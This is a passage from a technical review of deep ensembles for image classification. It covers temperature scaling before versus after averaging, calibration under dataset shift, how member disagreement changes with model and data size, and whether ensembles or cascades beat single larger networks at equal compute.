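This helps explain the good results for ensembles in an earlier benchmark. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several approximate Bayesian methods. The tests used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 16 kinds of image corruption at five levels each. The methods had similarly low ECEs when there was little corruption, but the ensembles had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy when there was more. The ECE of a temperature-scaled single network rose considerably as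 the corruption became more severe.

This is probably because ensemble members disagree more about unusual images, so averaging lowers confidence most on the images where they are most overconfident. A fixed temperature is the same for every image, however much the members disagree.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble does better simply because it has more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or severe corruption, which suggests that averaging itself matters. However, doubling the filters only about quadruples the weights in most layers, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as a single network. On CIFAR-10, ensembles kept improving up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain.

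Ensembles do not always improve calibration under shift. In the same benchmark, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, did better than ensembles on heavily rotated or displaced handwritten digits. On images with added noise, Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-10 networks, trained with mixup on 1,000 images, had an ECE of 0.066 individually and 0.151 as an ensemble. The benchmark's favourable ImageNet results therefore apply to ordinary networks that become overconfident under shift, and may not hold for networks that remain underconfident, as ConvNeXt did.

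### Scaling before or after averaging

Temperature scaling can correct an ensemble in two ways. One can fit a temperature to each member and then average the scaled probabilities, or average first and fit one temperature to the result. An average has no logits of its own, but the logarithms of its probabilities can take their place:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In the cat example, a temperature of 0.5 would raise the ensemble's confidence from 0.55 to 0.67.

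For familiar images, the evidence favours applying temperature scaling after averaging. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, this gave an ECE of 0.034, against 0.132 for scaling each member first. Only scaling after averaging corrects the underconfidence that averaging introduces.

A third option is to give all members the same temperature, chosen to calibrate the averaged prediction. Each member then stays slightly overconfident, and averaging brings the combined prediction close to calibration. This worked about as well as scaling after averaging, but it is more complicated to implement. Replacing the average with a median, or leaving out extreme predictions, did not consistently help.

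Wu and Gales compared the two orders on CIFAR-100 with ensembles of ten, choosing temperatures that minimised ECE:

| Architecture | No scaling | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Scaling after averaging was clearly better only for LeNet, and the differences for the three larger networks were within the variation between runs. Scaling members first can work this well if their temperatures are chosen to suit the average, as in Rahaman and Thiery's third option. When Wu and Gales calibrated each member separately, the LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet ensembles were all underconfident.

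The same happened when they combined different architectures. They calibrated an ensemble of each of the four architectures, then averaged the ensembles, giving the Wide ResNets the most weight. Although each ensemble had already been calibrated, the average was again slightly underconfident and needed its own temperature, which reduced its ECE from 0.022 to 0.012.

### Natural shifts in eight tasks

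Under distribution shift, the better order may be the opposite. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using eight tasks in which the images change in realistic ways:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | Subtypes within each class |
| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | Subtypes within each class |
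| Wildlife camera images | 182 | Location and class frequencies |
| Objects in DomainNet | 345 | Photographs become drawings, paintings or clip art |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients and disease frequency |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | Equipment, patients and disease frequency |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining |

The researchers trained 420 models. Of these, 240 started from random weights and covered six architectures and five training losses on every task. The other 180 started from foundation models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, which are pretrained on broad collections of images. The researchers formed each ensemble by drawing three models at random from one of the two groups. Members could differ in architecture, so these are not deep ensembles in the strict sense.

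On shifted images, the ensembles were better calibrated than single models, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues used. Scaling each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on these images than scaling afterwards. On familiar images, scaling afterwards gave the lower ECE in five tasks: the two sets of animals and objects, mammograms, chest X-rays and eye disease. The researchers judged that scaling before averaging gave the better overall balance.

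The second of the three illustrative cases suggests why. Averaging calibrated members gives a confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 82%, and a temperature fitted after averaging would raise the confidence to 82%. If a shift then lowers accuracy by ten points and confidence by five, both ensembles have an accuracy of 72%. The ensemble scaled before averaging also has a confidence of 72%, while the one scaled after averaging has a confidence of 77%, five points too high. As with single networks, initial underconfidence offsets the effect of a shift only when the shift adds about the same amount of overconfidence.

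Combining two training methods that discourage high confidence produced a similar trade-off. The methods were label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over more classes. Without any correction after training, ensembles of models trained with both methods were better calibrated under shift in all eight tasks than ensembles trained with the ordinary loss, but they often had a higher ECE on familiar images.

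Roschewitz and colleagues also added out-of-distribution images to the held-out set used to fit the calibrators. These were photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images, each with a target of equal probability for every class. Fitting a temperature to this mixture lowers confidence further. For single models, this improved calibration under shift in every task, even though textures are unrelated to mammograms or tissue slides. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based scaling, a more elaborate method designed for distribution shift. Adding textures also raised ECE on in-distribution images in several tasks.

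Adding textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles, whether the researchers applied temperature scaling before or after averaging. ECE under shift rose for eye disease, mammograms and tissue slides, and calibration worsened even more on familiar images. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the textures probably lowered it too far. The researchers therefore recommend textures for single models and ordinary temperature scaling of each member for ensembles.

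Starting from a foundation model improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall when each member's outputs were scaled before averaging. An earlier comparison of two ViT-B networks indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than size.

These findings are compatible with Rahaman and Thiery's advice to scale after averaging. Their clearest evidence for that order comes from familiar images. On noisy images, scaling after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.151 to 0.017, but they compared it with an unscaled ensemble rather than one whose members had been scaled first. They often used 30 members, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues used three. Confidence tends to fall as members are added, so scaling before averaging could leave a large ensemble underconfident even under shift.

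For images like those in training, it is safer to average first and fit one temperature to the result. If a shift is likely and no labelled images from the new source are available, it is reasonable to temperature-scale each member of a small ensemble before averaging, although this makes calibration somewhat worse on images like those in training.

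## Whether ensemble members disagree less as they grow

Averaging lowers an ensemble's confidence because its members disagree. Many systems also use this disagreement directly as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, for example to flag images unlike those in training. In most experiments on image classifiers, however, larger members disagree less, so low disagreement may reflect the size of the networks rather than the familiarity of the image. Lower disagreement does not always make unknown classes harder to detect, and the explanation for why larger members disagree less is still partly conjecture.

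### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty in two

The usual measure of disagreement starts from the entropy of a prediction:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. The entropy of an ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$ is the sum of two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{average entropy of members}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)}\ln\frac{p_k^{(m)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

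The disagreement term is the mutual information between the class and the choice of member. It is zero only if all members give the same probabilities. Researchers usually call the average entropy "aleatoric" and the disagreement "epistemic".

Three pairs of members that must choose between "cat" and "dog" show the difference:

| Member 1, probability of cat | Member 2, probability of cat | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
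|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The average prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog in every row, so the ensemble's confidence is the same in all three cases. In the first row, both members are uncertain, perhaps because the image is badly blurred. In the last row, each member is certain of a different class, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the image.

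The two labels are only approximate. If all members make the same mistake with the same confidence, the disagreement is zero even though more data could correct them. Disagreement in a deep ensemble also reflects random starting weights and image order, but not how the predictions would have changed with a different training set.

### Why averages disagree less than their parts

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Andreas Kirsch, 2024, revised 2025) attributes the fall in disagreement to averaging inside the networks. Kirsch begins with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

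Suppose that, on some unusual image, half of all trained networks would be certain of "cat" and the other half certain of "dog". Put the networks into random groups, average the predictions in each group, and treat the groups as members of a larger ensemble. Over many groups, the entropies would be:

| Networks per group | Total | Average entropy of groups | Disagreement between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
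| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.640 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

As the groups grow, each group's average prediction approaches 50% cat, so the averages become more alike. The total uncertainty stays the same, but more of it is labeled "aleatoric" and less "epistemic", even though the individual networks still disagree completely.

The rate follows from a standard approximation, which holds when the predictions differ little:

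$$\text{disagreement} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{\bar p_k}$$

Averaging $n$ independent predictions divides their variance by $n$, and therefore their disagreement by about $n$. For groups of ten in the example, the variance is 0.025 and the formula gives 0.05, close to the exact value of 0.053.

That result is mathematical, but the idea that one large network behaves like such a group is a hypothesis. If a wide network contains many sub-networks that each produce a prediction, and its output averages them, then two wide networks should disagree less than two narrow ones. An ensemble of wide networks would then miss the disagreement among the sub-networks inside each member. Kirsch suggests that the same internal averaging could explain why larger models sometimes appear better calibrated.

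What holds for a group of networks may not hold for a single network. Training adjusts the parts of a single network together to reduce one shared loss, so one part can learn to correct another's errors.

The theory of infinitely wide networks doesn't settle the matter either, because its answer depends on how the output is scaled. Suppose that each of $n$ hidden units in an untrained network adds a random contribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

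$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\right] = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

With the second scaling, the output is a true average, and differences between random networks vanish as width grows. With the first, which leads to the best-known infinite-width limit, a Gaussian process, the differences remain at any width. Width alone therefore does not necessarily remove disagreement, and the effect of training on real networks has to be measured.

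### Kirsch's experiments

Kirsch tested the proven part of the argument on 24 ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, with street-view house numbers as the unknown images. As he combined the networks into larger sub-ensembles, the sub-ensembles disagreed less with each other. Their disagreement also became less effective for detecting the house numbers, though only slowly.

The slow decline makes sense because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their size. If averaging divided the disagreement on every image by ten, the AUROC would not change. With real networks the reduction is not uniform, particularly on images where they disagree strongly. Also, with only 24 networks, larger groups mean fewer groups unless they overlap, so the estimate for each image is noisier.

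A second experiment used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no convolutions or attention. Disagreement shrank as the MLPs became wider, but OOD detection improved slightly. Wider networks may reduce disagreement by a larger proportion on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. For example, if disagreement fell from 0.10 to 0.02 on familiar images and from 0.30 to 0.15 on unfamiliar ones, it would be lower on both but separate them better.

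The third experiment tested the hypothesis more directly. If a large network averages hidden sub-models, then sub-models extracted from it should disagree. Kirsch extracted sub-models from pretrained vision models, including ResNets and vision transformers, and reports that this recovered epistemic uncertainty.

That result is consistent with implicit ensembling but is weak evidence for it. A large network has many more weights than it needs, so searching for diverse sub-models may create disagreement that had no role in the original prediction. The evidence would be stronger if larger networks contained more sub-models that err independently, and if the full network's output were close to their average.

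Restoring the "missing" disagreement between members would not guarantee better detection of OOD images. Abe and colleagues found in 2022 that diversity between members added little to an ensemble's OOD detection. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, where Bayesian inference can be exact, so that bad results could not be blamed on a poor approximation. They found that even proper inference with common architectures does not necessarily lead to good detection.

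### A hole where uncertainty should peak

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, varied both network width and the amount of training data. They expected disagreement to fall with more data and rise with more parameters, since a network with more parameters can fit the same data in more ways. They therefore expected the most disagreement from large networks trained on few images.

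They used MLPs with two hidden layers and obtained several predictions per image, either from an ensemble of ten networks or from 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout, each with a random half of the hidden units switched off. They divided all entropies by $\ln K$, so the highest possible value was 1.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, disagreement fell with more training images, as expected. It also fell as the networks became wider, at any fixed number of images. This held for both methods.

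On CIFAR-10, with the number of training images fixed, disagreement first rose with width and then fell. With more training images, the peak moved to wider networks. Disagreement dipped for the widest networks and smallest training sets, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to be highest. They named this dip the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Accuracy did not drop for the large networks, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the dip.

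Their expectation about parameters is questionable because many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so more ways to choose the weights need not mean more ways to classify an image. Less disagreement among larger networks is surprising only if the extra weights allow more varied predictions. If wide networks trained in the same way tend towards similar predictions, the members of an ensemble will disagree little even when many other predictions are consistent with the data.

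The number of training updates may also affect disagreement. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, 200 for CIFAR-10. At the same batch size, a network trained on 500 images would receive a hundredth as many updates as one trained on 50,000. Barely trained networks could all assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes and so agree. This might explain low disagreement on very small training sets, but it would not by itself explain why disagreement falls with width when the number of images is fixed.

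A related experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath supports the idea that small training sets are a special case. They trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10. More data reduced disagreement, as theory predicts, once the training set had about a thousand images, but increased it below that size. With large training sets, disagreement was clearly higher on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, but with small sets this difference disappeared. A user with little data would therefore see low disagreement and learn almost nothing from it about which predictions are wrong.

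The hole also affected OOD detection. Fellaji and Pennerath used images of clothing as the unknowns for MNIST, and house numbers for CIFAR-10. With MNIST, average disagreement was always higher on the unknown images, though for ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. With CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in two regions:

- Large networks trained on few images, where the hole lies, disagreed less about house numbers than about familiar images.
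- Small networks trained on many images did the same. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for this.

Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data. If the result for MLPs carries over, a large classifier trained on a large dataset is therefore outside both regions. A large network trained from scratch on a few hundred medical images might not be.

### Power laws for uncertainty

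Disagreement may shrink as networks and training sets grow without ever becoming small enough to ignore. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tried to describe the decline with a power law:

$$U(N) = c\,N^{-\gamma}$$

Here $U$ is the average uncertainty on a test set, $N$ is the number of training images, and $\gamma$ sets how fast $U$ falls as $N$ grows. They fitted separate exponents to the total entropy and to its aleatoric and epistemic parts, then did the same with the number of parameters in place of $N$.

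For linear regression, theory predicts that the epistemic part is inversely proportional to the amount of data (an exponent of 1) once there is enough data, so doubling the data halves it. The variance of an average of repeated measurements shrinks in the same way. No such result covers deep networks, where the data do not determine the weights uniquely.

Cutting epistemic uncertainty to a tenth takes 10 times as much data if the exponent $\gamma$ is 1, 100 times as much if it is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if it is 0.25.

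Rosso and colleagues trained ResNets, Wide ResNets and vision transformers on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the CIFAR datasets. They compared deep ensembles of five and ten members with Monte Carlo dropout and with methods that sample some or all of the weights. The uncertainties followed approximate power laws in most settings, but the exponents depended on the method, the architecture and the learning-rate schedule. They report on a poster that epistemic uncertainty fell fastest in deep ensembles.

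Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss, reversed the trend. When Rosso and colleagues combined it with dropout, epistemic uncertainty rose with the amount of data. They suspect that the method avoids regions where all the sampled networks would make similar predictions, but did not establish this.

Rosso and colleagues trained a six-layer vision transformer with dropout on 250,000 to 1.2 million images from a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty did not. They expected the second result, since more data cannot remove noise inherent in the images. Shrinking the images probably adds to that noise, so the balance between the two kinds of uncertainty may differ at full resolution.

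On CIFAR-100 with dropout, by contrast, aleatoric uncertainty, measured as the members' average entropy, fell faster with more data than epistemic uncertainty did. That average must therefore also include uncertainty that all members share because of limited knowledge. Kirsch's grouped ensembles have the same problem, since their "aleatoric" column included the disagreement inside each group.

### How strong is the claim that uncertainty persists?

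Rosso and colleagues conclude from these trends that even very large data sets typically do not make epistemic uncertainty negligible. They present this as an answer to people who think Bayesian methods are unnecessary when data are plentiful.

The image experiments support a slow decline, but only over a short range. Their training sets grew by a factor of four (from 25% to 100% of a collection) or about five (from 250,000 to 1.2 million images). Over such a range, a power law can look much like a curve that levels off or one that soon drops faster. A toy problem with two moon-shaped classes was a better test, with training sets of 100 to a million points. The trend over the first few thousand points was a good predictor of epistemic uncertainty up to a million points, but the network had only two hidden layers of 32 units.

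Dropout may also keep the measured uncertainty high. It switches off the same share of units however much data the network has seen, so some variation between passes may remain even when more data would no longer change the network. Deep ensembles showed the fastest decline, which is consistent with this explanation. Whether the remaining uncertainty is negligible also depends on its use, since a disagreement of 0.01 may not matter for the average confidence but still help rank images.

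### Do the findings conflict?

The collapse reported by Kirsch and by Fellaji and Pennerath and the persistence reported by Rosso and colleagues mostly concern different things, although they seem to contradict each other. Kirsch increased the size of the networks, while Rosso and colleagues base their claim on increasing the amount of data. When Fellaji and Pennerath varied the amount of data for ResNets, uncertainty behaved oddly only below about a thousand images, far fewer than the 12,500 in the smallest CIFAR-10 subset that Rosso and colleagues used.

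Rosso and colleagues also measured the effect of network size directly. In vision transformers with dropout, epistemic uncertainty fell slowly with the number of parameters, with power-law exponents below 0.2 in magnitude. A network ten times larger would therefore have at least 63% of the smaller one's epistemic uncertainty, so "collapse" overstates the decline. The measured aleatoric uncertainty hardly depended on size.

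This slow decline also suggests that at most a small part of a larger network's extra capacity acts like independent members of an implicit ensemble. In a network of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. If doubling the width doubled the number of independent sub-models, disagreement would halve while the parameters quadrupled, an exponent of 0.5. The measured slopes are much smaller. The comparison is rough, because Rosso and colleagues also varied patch size, depth and the number of attention heads, and because repeated dropout passes through one network are not separately trained networks.

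Larger networks do not necessarily disagree less, and studies conflict on the direction of the effect. Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty rose with model size under IVON, a training method that learns a spread for each weight as well as a value. Fellaji and Pennerath saw it rise and then fall on CIFAR-10. Studies of ensembles and dropout more often find that disagreement falls, but most of the evidence comes from small images and comparatively small networks.

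A disagreement threshold should therefore not carry over from one ensemble to another. Suppose a hospital sends images to a physician when disagreement exceeds 0.10, and then replaces its networks with larger ones whose disagreement is about 40% lower on every image. An image that used to score 0.15 would now score 0.09 and would not go to a physician, even though the ranking of the images is unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 0.06 would restore the old behaviour. The hospital would have to choose the new threshold using labelled images, just as it would to fit a new temperature.

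### A contrast from language models

Several families of language models come in many sizes, with separately trained versions of each size, which allows a comparison not yet possible for image classifiers. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that disagreement between these versions shrank as model size grew, with exponents of about 0.08 to 0.20, while the ensembles captured a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty.

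Both can happen because disagreement is only part of what the models do not know. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from the NLL of the members and subtract an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. They treat the rest as epistemic uncertainty and split it in two:

$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{members' avoidable loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_{\text{ens}}}_{\text{removed by averaging}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{ens}} - E}_{\text{still left}}$$

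Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{ens}}$ the ensemble's loss and $E$ the unavoidable loss. The first part on the right measures disagreement, because it is zero when all members make the same predictions. The second contains errors that the members share, for example because all are too small to represent the right answer.

In one family, the first part fell with an exponent of 0.162 and the second with an exponent of 0.240. If disagreement accounted for 10% of the avoidable loss at one size, it would account for about 12% in models ten times larger, even though disagreement had fallen by 31%. The increase is modest and depends on $E$, which nobody can observe directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this their most important limitation.

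They argue that the power laws of Rosso and colleagues also describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. If image classifiers behave in the same way, disagreement could fall even as the ensemble captures more of its members' remaining epistemic uncertainty. Testing this on ImageNet would require independently trained networks of several sizes and an estimate of how much error is unavoidable because the photographs and their labels are ambiguous.

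## One large network or several small ones for the same compute

Most of the ensemble results so far compare several networks with one network the size of a single member, so the ensemble uses several times as much computation. That computation could instead be used to train a single larger network. In a 2021 workshop talk, *Uncertainty Modeling from 50M to 1B*, Tran argued that the gains would shrink or vanish if an ensemble of ten were compared with one model scaled up tenfold. Later experiments support this only in part. On ImageNet, pairs of very small convolutional networks do slightly worse than a single network that uses the same total computation, but pairs of somewhat larger ones can do better. With vision transformers pretrained on huge collections, the single larger network tends to do better.

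### What to hold equal

Doubling the width of a convolutional network roughly quadruples its parameters and its MACs, because most layers then have twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Four networks therefore cost about as much as one network of twice the width. Other ways of spending the same computation do not keep the two counts together:

| Compared with one convolutional network | Parameters | MACs per image |
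|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of four | 4 times | 4 times |
| One network of twice the width | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| The same network on images with twice the height and width | the same | about 4 times |
| BatchEnsemble of four, whose members share most weights | about the same | about 4 times |

Whether a BatchEnsemble outperforms a single network can depend on whether the two are matched by parameters or by MACs. With parameters matched, the single network is the original one, so the BatchEnsemble needs only a small improvement to come out ahead. It may well do worse when MACs are matched, because the single network then uses four times as many MACs as the original.

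Even with equal MACs, an ensemble of four may take less time to classify one image (latency) than a deeper network, because its members can run at the same time on four processors, whereas the deeper network's layers have to run one after another. Each member can also be trained on a smaller machine than the large network would need, though the total training compute is still the sum over all members.

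Researchers can also compare an ensemble with a single network that has the same accuracy, rather than one that uses the same compute. This shows whether averaging improves the confidences in ways that a better single network would not, but it doesn't show which option uses less compute.

### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, held the number of parameters equal. They trained VGGs and Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in sizes up to eight times the usual one, and tuned weight decay and dropout for each size. They measured the calibrated NLL, which is the NLL at the best temperature. For single VGGs, the calibrated NLL fell steadily as the networks grew, while the uncalibrated NLL fell, rose and fell again. The best temperature rose with size in these experiments, a pattern that the ImageNet studies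 do not show.

Theory predicts how an ensemble's NLL should fall as members are added. For one image, let $\mu$ be the mean probability that trained networks give to the correct class, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that probability between networks. At a fixed temperature, the expected NLL of $n$ averaged networks is approximately

$$\mathrm{NLL}_n \approx -\ln\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

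If half of all networks assign the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other half assign it 0.5, then the mean $\mu$ is 0.7 and the variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.04. The NLL is about 0.398 for one network, 0.367 for an ensemble of four and 0.357 for an infinitely large ensemble, so four members achieve three quarters of the possible reduction.

Real ensembles improved slightly more slowly than $1/n$, but still followed a power law. For VGGs on CIFAR-100, Lobacheva and colleagues fitted one curve to ensembles of $n$ standard networks, each with 15.3 million parameters, and another to single networks with $s$ parameters:

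$$\text{ensemble: } 0.80 + 0.31\,n^{-0.74} \qquad\qquad \text{single network: } 0.99 + 210.6\,s^{-0.45}$$

These curves give the following calibrated NLLs for equal numbers of parameters:

| Total parameters | One network | Ensemble of standard networks |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3 million | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30.6 million | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| 61.2 million | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| 122.4 million | 1.04 | 0.87 |

According to these fits, a single VGG of any size would never get below 0.99, a value that two standard VGGs already reach. This limit is an extrapolation, but all the sizes in the table are within the range the researchers tested.

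Splitting the budget helped even when it was smaller than one standard network, and the best number of members was usually much higher than one. An ensemble with relatively few members was only moderately slower to train and run than the single wide network. The power laws could be used to predict the best split, or one next to it, after training six networks.

Larger Wide ResNets gained less from ensembling, and the calibrated NLL of VGG ensembles began to rise once the individual networks passed a certain size. Lobacheva and colleagues suspect that their largest networks needed more regularisation, because the effect was stronger with regularisation switched off. Wide networks also disagreed less with one another, as in other studies, which may contribute to the effect.

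The CIFAR datasets have only 50,000 training images each, so a standard VGG probably has more capacity than it needs and would gain little from being larger. This favours splitting the compute among several small networks, but a harder task could give a different result.

### Matching accuracy instead of cost

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. The wider network helped mostly on the same images as the ensemble. Per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 between the two on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles of equal performance.

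They also asked whether disagreement carries information that the members' own uncertainty lacks. For this they used a quadratic measure of uncertainty, $U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2$, which splits into the same two parts as entropy:

$$\underbrace{U(\bar p)}_{\text{ensemble}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m U\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{average member}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}\big[p_k\big]}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

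Here the disagreement term equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score beats its members' average.

Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five members each. Disagreement among members was higher on shifted images, as expected. But when they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

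Among single networks, accuracy on ordinary images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. In a final test, Abe and colleagues used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks to check whether ensembles of four are more accurate on shifted images than this relationship predicts. They were not, and they also did no better than predicted on NLL, the Brier score or a root-mean-square calibration error. Mixing architectures within an ensemble made no difference. The test could not use ECE, because a network's ECE on ordinary images barely predicts its ECE on shifted ones.

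These results are good evidence that an ensemble's advantage under distribution shift comes from being a better classifier overall. Because the comparisons matched performance rather than computation, they do not show that a single network provides the same quality for the same compute. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and that the choice between the two may depend on the available budget.

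### Equal computation on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis (2023) made the comparison at equal MACs in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*. They used ImageNet to train five sizes of EfficientNet (B0 to B4) and five of MobileNet-V2, another family of efficient convolutional networks. They trained each size twice so they could compare a pair of smaller networks with one larger network from the same family.

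The selective classification comparison used coverage at a selective risk of 5% and selective risk at a coverage of 80%. Pairs of networks were slightly worse than larger single networks at the low end of the compute range and could beat them at the high end, probably because the first increases in size improve a small network the most. Once a family's gains from size slow down, adding a second network improves results more than using the same compute for a larger one.

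The results for unknown classes favoured pairs more clearly. Xia and Bouganis used the energy score on two sets of unknown images, a varied one from Open Images and one of plants from iNaturalist. They set the threshold to accept 80% or 95% of known images and measured the false positive rate, the share of unknown images that also passed. Scaling up usually lowered this rate, but larger EfficientNets did not always do better on the plants. A pair reliably had a lower rate than its members.

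The task closest to practice is to reject both images from unknown classes and misclassified images from known ones. On this task, pairs of EfficientNets consistently did better than a single larger network with the same compute, even though they had done slightly worse at low compute when all images came from known classes.

### The window-based cascade

A cascade runs the second network only for images on which it could change the outcome. Earlier cascades passed on the images about which the first network was least confident. This efficiently improves accuracy, but in selective classification the classifier will reject most of those images anyway, so a second opinion on them is wasted. Xia and Bouganis instead pass on the images closest to the threshold between accepting and rejecting:

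1. On held-out images, find the confidence threshold $\tau$ at which the first network meets the target, for example a risk of 5%.
2. Mark out a window around $\tau$ that contains the 10% of held-out images just above it and the 10% just below.
3. Run the first network on each new image. If its confidence lies outside the window, keep this result and stop.
4. If the confidence lies inside the window, run the second network too and average the two predictions.
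5. Accept or reject the image using a new threshold, fitted on held-out images to the final confidences of the whole system.

For instance, with a threshold of 0.70 and a window from 0.55 to 0.82, images with a confidence of 0.99 or 0.20 stop after the first network. Only images inside the window, such as one with a confidence of 0.68, go on to the second network, because a small change in confidence could reverse the decision.

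The window contains 20% of the images, so the average cost should be 1.2 times that of one network. Xia and Bouganis confirmed this with ResNet-50s on ImageNet. Throughput is for a graphics processor handling 256 images at a time, and latency is for one image on an ordinary processor:

| | Coverage at 5% risk | Risk at 80% coverage | MACs (billions) | Images per second | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
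| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 | 826 | 39.7 |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 | 439 | 84.2 |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 | 687 | 50.6 |
| Packed Ensemble of four | 53.7% | 12.7% | 9.29 | 335 | 67.6 |

Out of 50,000 images, the single network can classify 27,100 at a 5% error rate, the ensemble 28,750 and the cascade 28,500. The cascade therefore gains 2.8 of the ensemble's 3.3 percentage points of coverage, with 20% more MACs than one network instead of 100% more. The table includes no larger ResNet, so it cannot show that a second network is the best use of the extra MACs. In the EfficientNet experiments, which do include larger networks, cascades beat single networks at every level of computation, and a cascade of two B2 networks had about the same coverage at a 5% error rate as one B4, with less than 30% of the MACs.

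A Packed Ensemble divides the channels of one network into groups that act as ensemble members and run in parallel. The version in the table needed more than twice the MACs of the single network and still had lower coverage at 5% risk, though its risk at 80% coverage was slightly lower. Xia and Bouganis suspect that a ResNet-50 has less spare capacity to divide on ImageNet than on small images. The Packed Ensemble also uses more MACs and processes fewer images per second than the ordinary ensemble of two networks, but it classifies a single image faster than those two networks run in sequence.

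The cascade reduces only the average computation. Both networks still have to be trained and stored, and an image inside the window takes about twice as long as one outside it. The second network also helps only near the chosen threshold. Outside the window, the confidences come from the first network alone, so a user who later wants a risk of 2% instead of 5% has to move the window.

### Why unknown images slow the cascade down

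The window is based on known images, so if the mix of images changes, many more than planned can fall inside it. The problem is worst when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, because known images are rare near that threshold and unknown ones are common.

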